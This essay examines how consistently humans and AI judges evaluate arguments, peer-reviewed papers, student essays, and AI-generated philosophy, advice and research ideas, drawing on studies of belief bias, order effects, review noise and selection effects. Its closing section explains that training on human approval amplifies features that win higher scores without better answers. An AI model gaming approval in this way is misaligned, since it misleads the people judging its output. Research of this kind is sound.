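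These percentages don't measure how often readers misjudge real essays. *Uncertain deduction* (Evans et al., 2015) argues that such tasks fit real-world reasoning poorly, because they tell people to assume the premises and treat every statement as simply true or false. The researchers find the high error rates unsurprising, since people usually need special training to reason well in this way. But the direction of the error matters for anyone reading an essay or a chatbot's advice, because readers are most likely to miss that an argument is weak when they already believe its conclusion.

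The third experiment also suggests that people judge arguments inconsistently. Each student solved every kind of problem twice, with the terms of both premises swapped in the second version. The swap makes no logical difference, since "no cigarettes are inexpensive" means the same as "no inexpensive things are cigarettes". Of the 16 students who accepted a valid but unbelievable argument in one version, nine accepted it in the other, compared with eight of the 16 who rejected it. A student's answer to one version therefore barely predicted their answer to the other, although the two versions also dealt with different topics, which may explain some of the changes.

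### Philosophers and the order of cases

Trained people may judge arguments better than students with no experience of syllogisms. Philosophers practise judging arguments for years, and many know the trolley problem well. In one version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Many people think it is permissible to flip the switch but not to push someone. Some philosophers defend this distinction with the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

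In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Philosophers rated switching and pushing as morally equivalent 54% of the time when they saw switching first, and 73% of the time when they saw pushing first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for people outside universities. Among 91 respondents with a philosophy PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, they were 50% and 75%.

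In their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (94% had PhDs) and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switching scored an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second (0.18 standard deviations). As a result, 24% of respondents rated the two actions the same when switching came first, compared with 45% when pushing came first.

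The study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers, but it found no reliable one. In one analysis, order seemed to affect philosophers slightly less than other people. But it seemed to affect ethics specialists more than other philosophers. The share of specialists who rated the paired cases the same went from 26% to 56% depending on the order, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. Neither difference between groups was statistically significant. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected.

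The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the paired cases the same (39% compared with 54%). But the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the others.

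The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill, for example, 800 people. They could save 200 for certain, or take a gamble that had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Philosophers chose the gamble 32% of the time when the options said how many people would be saved, and 79% of the time when equivalent options said how many would die. The figures for other participants were 43% and 83%.

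Some of this may be good reasoning. A person who condemns pushing and then rates switching lower to be consistent is doing something sensible, much like adjusting principles and judgements about cases to reach reflective equilibrium. But people who see switching first do not become equally tolerant of pushing, so their final judgements depend on the order of the cases. Although the experiments compared different groups and did not test any one philosopher in both orders, the researchers assigned the order at random, so many participants would presumably have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

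The evidence that order affects which general principles philosophers endorse is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing switching first, compared with 46% after seeing pushing first. The later study found no such effect (59% and 62%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman say their main result surprised them, and they still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist order effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a 2021 guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects in moral philosophers.

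### Two committees, one paper

People judge trolley problems in a minute or two, and the cases are invented. Academic reviewers assess whole papers, usually in their own field, and discuss them before a decision. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how much a paper's outcome depends on which reviewers it gets.

Cortes and Lawrence, the conference's chairs in 2014, sent about a tenth of that year's submissions to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. They disagreed more about acceptances than this figure suggests, because most of their agreement was about rejections. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

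Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23.0% of them, compared with about 35.1% if they had accepted the same proportion at random. Once again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 for a special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

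The chairs then asked senior reviewers about the 203 papers on which the committees had disagreed, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how much a contribution mattered. In others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The 23% therefore includes both differences of taste and mistakes.

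Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in reviewers' scores was a matter of opinion. They split each score into a part that all reviewers of the paper shared, a part for how harsh the reviewer generally was, and a part for that reviewer's own view of that paper. After they removed general harshness, the shared part and the personal part each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. Even co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time, in a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe.

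Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly without being right, for example if both accepted the papers with the most references. As a rough test of correctness, they counted how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but real one among the rejected papers that they could trace (0.22). One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but bad at spotting strong ones. However, citations are a flawed measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation among them harder to find.

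### Marks that don't rank

Human marks for short essays can be even less consistent. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used human marks as a standard for judging AI markers. Five experienced markers at Durham University graded scripts that each contained five essays of about 300 words, on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Some of the essays were written by AI, but the markers did not know which ones.

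Across 55 scripts, the average correlation between two markers' rankings was 0.054, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Yet two markers' marks differed by only 6.84 out of 100 on average. Marks can be this close even when markers disagree about which scripts are better, because most marks were near the overall average of 66.

The low correlation may have causes other than careless marking. The scripts may have been similar in quality, leaving little to rank, and with only 55 of them the true correlation could be as high as 0.31. The markers also gave one overall mark for everything from content to style. Agreement was much better on short physics questions, where three markers gave identical marks to 77% of 1,151 answers. Most of those answers were worth only one or two marks, which makes agreement easier, but markers also had a definite answer to look for. Essays about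 philosophy or how to live are more like the Durham essays, where markers had no such answer to look for.

### What training and numbers can fix

Defenders of expertise can point to tasks on which philosophers do better than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Livengood and colleagues (2010), who found that philosophers did unusually well on short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. They also cite the psychologist Deanna Kuhn (1991), who found that philosophy graduate students were substantially better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Evaluating arguments is closer to judging an essay than rating a trolley case is. But philosophers may have been better at such tasks before they studied philosophy, and teaching people to reason doesn't always work. Cheng and colleagues (1986) found that 40 hours of lectures on formal logic did not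 improve undergraduates' performance on a test of reasoning about "if" statements.

Training people to apply a particular standard may help more. The Berlin wisdom raters spent about a week learning to score transcripts, and each scored only one criterion at a time. Cortes and Lawrence similarly suggest that conference reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the committee agree on how to combine the scores. At present, two reviewers may see the same strengths and weaknesses in a paper but reach opposite verdicts because one cares more about rigour and the other about originality.

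As that example shows, disagreement does not prove that anyone has made an error. Cortes and Lawrence even see some benefit in it, because if reviewers are going to make mistakes, varied ones are less likely to exclude the same type of paper every time. This defence applies when two reviewers weigh originality differently, but not when they disagree about whether a proof contains a mistake.

Another remedy is to pool the verdicts of several judges who work independently. Personal quirks then tend to cancel out, while whatever the judges are all responding to remains. If r is the correlation between two judges' scores, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges as

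kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

In 2014 the average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.55. If each committee counts as one judge, the formula gives a reliability of 0.71 for the average of two committees and 0.83 for four, so each extra committee helps less than the one before. For the Durham essays, Yeadon and colleagues put the reliability of a single marker at 0.035. At that level, the average of all five markers would have a reliability of only about 0.15. Reaching 0.8 would take around 110 markers, which few student essays and even fewer chatbot answers will ever get.

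Pooling judgements can also reduce inconsistency if the irrelevant influence varies from judge to judge. If half of a group of philosophers sees the switching case first and half sees the pushing case first, the average doesn't depend on one order. If they all see the switching case first, a larger group only gives a more precise estimate of the same skewed answer. When judges disagree about quality because they value different things, pooling produces a stable ranking, but that ranking is a compromise between their standards and doesn't show which standard is best.

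Pooling judgements cannot correct an error about logic that most of the judges share. If five readers each independently have a 70% chance of judging an argument correctly, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. But in the third belief-bias experiment, only 33% of answers correctly rejected the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If each of the five readers has a 33% chance of being right, a majority will be right only about 20% of the time, and adding more readers lowers that figure further. A reviewer who finds the faulty step in a proof can help more by showing it to the others than by adding another score to the average.

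## How have people fared at judging AI-written philosophy, advice and research?

Some studies have asked people to identify which texts AI wrote, and others have asked them to judge how good AI-generated texts are. These tasks are easy to confuse, but a person can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a teacher may recognise a chatbot's essay by its tidy headings without being able to tell whether the argument works. A doctor may see that a piece of advice is dangerous without suspecting that a chatbot wrote it.

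In 2024, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, could enter a short story contest with work written by themselves, by AI or by both. Three judges scored the 41 entries without knowing how each was written. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, recalls that all three felt certain AI had played a large part in one oddly worded story about fish, but a student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it without AI. A more natural-sounding story was entirely AI-generated and had taken its student less than an hour.

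Park, the head judge, concludes that telling human and AI writing apart is virtually impossible, which is a lot to infer from one contest. The judges' mistake about who wrote the fish story doesn't show that they evaluated it badly, and their scores may have been fair. They placed all four AI-only stories in the middle of the field and gave first prize to a story a student had written with help from the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet.

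### Telling Dennett from an imitation

In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported an early philosophy experiment that also tested whether people could tell AI-written text from human writing. The experiment is now dated because it used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his writing about consciousness. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best. Participants then tried to find Dennett's answer among the five. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

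Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answers to ten questions from among a language model's answers. They were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had predicted 80%. On two questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. The 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well. The 98 ordinary participants, who had to say which answer came from a real human philosopher, did little better than chance.

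A background in philosophy therefore seems to have helped, and specialist knowledge of Dennett seems to have added little. But participants were identifying Dennett's answers, not judging whether they were right. Someone who thinks Dennett was wrong about consciousness could still have scored 100% by recognising his views.

### A competition for AI-written philosophy

Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, and Elliott Thornley are now running the first AI Philosophy Competition, which asks philosophers to evaluate AI-written philosophy instead. Forethought, which also published the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, is funding it. According to Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, the competition aims to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way that is transparent to philosophers.

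Entrants can submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI must have generated most of each essay, though people may give some guidance. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay in a separate report. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and nine other philosophers, with more to come. The three best essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can share out another $5,000 for creative methods. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

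AI has mainly written every entry, so the judges can't favour a human entrant over a machine, but the results won't directly show how AI-written philosophy compares with human work. Entrants may generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three, so a good winner would partly reflect the entrant's own judgement. An essay picked from hundreds is also weaker evidence of what a model usually produces than an essay from a single attempt, and the methodology reports should help show how much selection took place. Each judge's scores would also be useful, because the contest could produce a winner even if the philosophers agreed no better than the Durham physics markers.

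Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, has already had to evaluate an argument about the competition without being sure who wrote it. On 1 October 2026 he heard from a correspondent calling itself Clips, which claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. Clips had an essay of about 2,300 words, generated with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but could not enter it because the rules require a human custodian to provide a real name and email address for any autonomous agent. Clips objected that the results would then show only what AI does when a human vouches for it.

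Weinberg wondered whether the email was a joke, but he could see that its objection was muddled without knowing who had written it. The objection might mean that crediting the human entrants is misleading, or that AI produces different philosophy when a human vouches for it, and these are separate complaints.

### What ordinary readers prefer

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate short explanations of why an action was right or wrong, without telling them that GPT-4 had written some and university students had written the others. Participants rated GPT-4's moral reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked them which explanations came from a computer, they did better than chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognised the computer's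 answers because they seemed better.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Americans, again without knowing the source, rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

These results are good evidence that people find AI-generated moral advice acceptable, which matters because people don't benefit from advice they won't listen to. They are much weaker evidence that the advice is wise. Participants in the second study read about other people's dilemmas, so they could not tell whether the advice fitted facts missing from the letters. They also never saw what happened to anyone who followed the advice, and they had nothing like the week of training that the Berlin wisdom researchers gave their raters.

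Readers' approval is an especially weak test of a model that developers have trained to win approval. As with Goldman's experts, readers' preference is good evidence of wisdom only if they are much less likely to prefer unwise advice than wise advice. Neither study tested whether this is true.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) give a reason to doubt human judgement of AI-generated text, at least for literature. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. Readers with no special knowledge of poetry then judged whether each poem was by AI or a person. They were right 46.6% of the time, worse than chance, because they took the AI poems for human work more often than the poets' own. In a second experiment, readers also tended to rate the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

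Few critics would conclude that ChatGPT 3.5 was a better poet than Dickinson. Porter and Machery suggest that readers enjoyed its poems more because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. If so, the readers were partly rating how easy a poem was to follow on first reading, which is a minor merit in poetry.

In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, the journalist Manzoor describes a comparison he ran in 2026 with his non-fiction writing class at University College London. He handed out one of his own columns and a version that ChatGPT had written in his style, without saying which was which. Most of the students preferred ChatGPT's version because they thought it was better argued and more clearly structured, and a few even found it more personal. Many were international students who did not recognise his references to the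 politician Nigel Farage or to Pulp's song "Disco 2000". Students who subscribed to newspapers were the least persuaded by the AI version, and one called it cold.

This is an anecdote about a single pair of columns, told by the author of the losing one. Even so, I don't think the students were simply mistaken. If value depends on the reader, a column full of references that a student doesn't recognise is worth less to that student. It was harder for the students to judge how well the column would work for the British newspaper readers Manzoor had in mind.

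### Experts rate AI research ideas

Experts should be better at judging work in their own field. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested this in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They paid 49 researchers to write one research idea each and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The 79 reviewers, who wrote 298 reviews, therefore had to judge the ideas largely without knowing their source.

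On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores were much closer (4.85 and 4.68), and that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers who wrote the human ideas may not have submitted their best, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85), but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

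Despite the clear result on novelty, the reviewers barely agreed about individual ideas. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS in 2021 agreed 66.0% of the time. Averaging about a hundred reviews can still reveal a difference between the AI and human ideas.

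A much larger study asked scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses about questions they had already researched. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints (papers released before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The researchers used an AI model to extract each paper's research question and background, but left out the scientists' own hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses from this material. Each scientist who took part received five and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true they were, and how willing he or she would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

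The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. They rated these ideas as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. This may be a bias in favour of their own work, or it may reflect knowledge, because a scientist with good reasons to believe one hypothesis will have some of the same reasons to believe a similar one. Only testing the hypotheses could distinguish between these explanations. More senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality any lower. Every idea came from a model, so the ratings don't show whether the scientists would have treated colleagues' ideas the same way.

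Social scientists rated the AI ideas lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in the other fields did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models tend to reproduce the most typical patterns in their training data, and so have less to imitate in fields where researchers disagree about what they are studying. If that is right, philosophy should be difficult for models too.

People who read only a few ideas could not see some of the weaknesses. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. The 26 models in the later study hardly ever proposed that one thing has no effect on another, and all of them did so less often than the human scientists. A biologist who received five hypotheses, all predicting some effect, could not have noticed this pattern without seeing thousands of the models' other hypotheses.

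### Automated judges

Experts are expensive and inconsistent, but in the 2024 study AI judges did even worse at evaluating the ideas. The best automated judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, agreed with the human reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time, and four others agreed between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. The AI ideas received an average overall score of 5.34 when the lead author chose them by hand, compared with 4.85 when the model chose them.

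Bao and colleagues gave three newer systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, the same instructions as the scientists. The correlation between the systems' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The systems also gave most ideas similar marks, a little above the middle of the scale, and asking them to use extreme scores made little difference. More recent models may do better.

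Training on the scientists' ratings helped considerably. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. For novelty, the biology version was right 69% of the time and the social science version 64%, while the best ready-made model of human preferences scored 49%. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. But these scores only measure how well the model predicts scientists' ratings. If scientists undervalue unfamiliar ideas, a model trained on their ratings will probably undervalue them too.

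### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Researchers rarely go back to check whether a first judgement was right. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each from the 2024 study, 24 from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher chose some topics and was randomly assigned an idea from among them. They could change the details of the experiments but not the central method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, wrote 181 reviews. The table compares average scores out of 10 for the proposals and the finished projects.

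| Measure | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas as projects | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas as projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, which may complicate the comparison. However, reviewers judged both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score.

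The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and some scored it on the assumption that it would. One wrote that an AI idea was exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once the results were in, reviewers could see, for example, that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic instruction to show empathy. They also noticed problems that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing requirements.

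Some AI proposals also included plans that were impractical to carry out. One called for native speakers of many languages to check its results, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human checking. Leaving out the six AI ideas with this kind of problem does not change the main result.

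An idea's scores as a proposal correlated only weakly with its scores as a project on most measures. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the AI proposals that most excited reviewers tended to become less exciting papers. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers explains part of this, but it should affect human and AI ideas alike, so it doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further.

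### Judges who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI-written papers reviewed by people who had worked on the same problems. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data meets data unlike what it learned from. For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and extra computing power to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The reviewers had written the original papers and knew that AI had produced the new ones.

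They rejected both, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. In the paper about tables, the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signals could help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". A reader needs little expertise to see the fallacy when it is stated plainly, but the paper's dense prose obscured it, and Nguyen complained that he could not quickly tell what was important.

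The authors were impressed by the agents' reviews of earlier research and thought one or two minor findings were interesting. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled those the authors had started with. Reviewers who had seen only those hypotheses might have given them good scores, as happened with the AI proposals in the 2024 study. But the agents later gave up their most ambitious hypotheses, within ten hours, because of small, weak tests. A researcher who had spent months on the question was well placed to recognise that these tests proved very little.

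The agents also asked AI systems to review their drafts. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early versions, but the agents' own AI reviewers never did, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. However, they ranked those objections poorly, listing fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed their approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, the reviews cannot show whether the AI reviewers could have recognised a good one. For the same reason, we can't tell from this case whether the human authors could have recognised one.

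Those authors may also have preferred their own approach to the problem, and knowing that AI wrote a text can lower a reader's opinion of it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that the papers were too poor for either to have changed the verdict. They saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but their evidence still comes from only two research questions.

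Blind review would hide whether an AI wrote a paper, but it makes weak papers more likely to succeed by luck. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Its developers disclosed how many they had submitted, but others might report only their successes. If 20 poor papers each had a 10% chance of acceptance, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one got in.

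Both the finished experiments and the authors' months of work gave judges information that a first reader lacked. Carlsmith notes that philosophy has no equivalent of the finished experiments. But a philosopher could have something like the authors' inside knowledge if asked to review an AI essay on the question behind their own unpublished paper. They would know which objections their earlier drafts had failed to answer, and so which ones the AI essay had to address. They would also have grown attached to one answer over months of work, which could make the review unfair.

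## Why can fluent AI-generated text mislead a careful reader?

Most readers of an AI-generated essay have not spent months working on its question. They must judge it from the text alone, and some of what impresses them has little to do with the reasoning. In a comment on the July 2026 Daily Nous post *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham described marking 49 students' answers to a question in his ethics exam. He noticed that he tended to mark answers in elegant handwriting leniently and scrawled ones harshly.

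Fluent prose may affect readers in a similar way. A clear, well-organised essay is some evidence that the person who wrote it has thought about the subject, because muddled thinking often leads to muddled prose. It is weaker evidence when a language model produced the wording, because a model can give a bad argument the same correct grammar, neat paragraphs and confident tone as a good one.

### Depth in vague sentences

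Grammar alone can make a sentence seem to mean something. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, compare "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" with the same words in a different order, "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". The second is obviously nonsense. The first is also a random collection of buzzwords, but its grammar implies that somebody was trying to communicate something.

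In their first study, 279 students at the University of Waterloo rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The sentences came from websites that combine impressive words at random. The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. More than a quarter of the students gave the sentences an average above 3, and only 18% gave one below 2.

Readers did distinguish to some extent between random sentences and motivational quotations. In the fourth study, American adults gave the random sentences an average rating of 2.29 and quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" an average of 3.13. But people who rated one kind highly tended to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.43), so some of them were simply generous. People who did better on reasoning problems gave the random sentences lower ratings in all four studies. The evidence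 that they were also better at telling the two kinds apart was mixed.

The participants had an excuse, because the researchers asked them to think about what each sentence might mean and never hinted that it might mean nothing. Chatbots also rarely produce random buzzwords. A more realistic danger is a sentence like this invented one, at the end of a paragraph about justice: "Justice is less a destination than a practice of shared attention." It sounds thoughtful, but it is hard to say what would make it false. A reader who stops to think about it can probably come up with an interesting interpretation and then give the essay credit for it.

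A chatbot's vague advice can also seem to fit the reader's life when it would fit almost anyone's. Pennycook and colleagues describe a 1949 demonstration in which the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what looked like individual personality sketches. All the students had received the same 13 statements from an astrology book, such as one about needing other people's admiration. Every student accepted at least eight of them.

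Using AI judges may not solve this problem. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) repeated the rating task with GPT-4 and several smaller models, and found the bias that its title describes. Those models are now old, but the result matters because developers use AI systems to rate other models' answers during training.

### The author who must have meant something

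In *The Guru Effect*, the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber discusses writers who are admired for their obscurity. Obscurity is normally a flaw, but he observes that readers too often judge something profound because they have failed to grasp it. In the French version, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), he recalls his life in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida, who were known for being hard to interpret. Sperber is concerned about readers who admire a text they don't understand, not those who decline to judge it.

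He explains this partly by how people trust and interpret others. If a reader already believes an author is brilliant, the most natural explanation for a baffling page is that its meaning is too deep to take in at once. The effect can also grow, because each admirer's enthusiasm gives others a reason to keep looking for a deep meaning.

Readers may give a difficult passage the benefit of the doubt even when its author isn't famous. This can happen with AI-generated text, which rarely comes from a revered author, though such text is usually easy to read. A commenter on the Daily Nous post, writing as Meme, had given Claude a half-written paper to see how it would continue. Some of the reasoning was hard to follow, and Meme had no confidence that it made sense or was worth trying to understand. Meme then realised that they had nearly always assumed a hard passage by a human author would turn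 out to be coherent. Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, had also worked through difficult texts because she believed the author must have meant something. Now she sometimes finds out afterwards that the text was garbled nonsense produced by a language model.

This assumption is usually sensible with human authors. Someone who has spent a year on a paper probably had a reason for each step, and a reader who gives up at the first obscure sentence will miss a lot of good philosophy. But an AI-generated passage may be one that nobody has ever understood, including the person who sent it.

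Careful readers may be especially vulnerable to fluent AI-generated text because they are good at repairing arguments. Suppose an essay argues that people cannot be blamed for what they cannot control, and therefore that punishment is always wrong. A charitable reader may supply the missing premise that only blame can justify punishment, perhaps without noticing. The reader then remembers a complete argument, even though the essay left out that premise, which may be hard to defend. A reader who assumes that every difficult AI-generated passage is nonsense makes the opposite mistake and will sometimes skip one that makes sense.

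A third commenter, Alice, wasn't surprised by Meme's distrust, because language models had so often made things up and still assert uncertain claims much more readily than experts do. But such caution only helps readers who know or suspect that AI wrote the text.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

The AI-generated texts people read have usually been chosen by somebody because they looked good. A person may ask a chatbot for several versions of an essay and keep the one that seems best, as entrants in the AI Philosophy Competition can. Choosing by apparent quality also favours texts that the person choosing has overrated, so mistakes in judging quality matter more than they would if readers came across texts at random.

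A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a judge's score for each text is its true quality plus an error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. If we use that standard deviation as the unit, the standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring text has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Since quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, each provides half of this, about 1.77. The judge has chosen a text that is much better than average, but only half as far above average as it seems.

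If the judge's error has a standard deviation of s, the expected quality of the chosen text is 2.51 ÷ √(1 + s²), and the expected error is s² times that. The table shows how both change as the judge becomes less reliable.

| Spread of the judge's error, where the spread of quality is 1 | Expected score of the chosen text | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect judge) | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
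| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

When a judge picks the text they score highest from a set, noisier scoring leads them to pick a worse text and rate it more highly. If we treat whatever the markers of the Durham physics essays agreed on as quality, a marker as unreliable as they were (reliability 0.035) would give the top score out of 100 essays to one less than half a standard deviation better than average.

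Generating more texts still improves the quality of the one selected. With equal spreads, the best-scoring text of 1,000 has an expected quality of about 2.29 instead of 1.77. But the judge's expected overestimate of that text also rises to about 2.29.

Readers depend less on their own judgement when they have a reliable way to check a text, as mathematicians do with proofs. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also commenting on the Daily Nous post, reported a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. This account is second-hand, but it shows that a paper can be sound without being worth reading. Mathematicians still need judgement to decide which papers deserve to be read, while philosophers also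 need it to assess soundness.

The model assumes that the judge's errors are random. If they are, a second judge with independent errors would give the chosen text an average score of 1.77, which matches its true average quality. But a second judge who shares the first one's weakness for a confident tone or a long list of references would overrate the text too.

### Training on approval

Training a model on people's approval is similar to choosing the best text many times, except that the choices also change the model. If a feature earns answers higher scores without making them better, training will tend to produce more of that feature.

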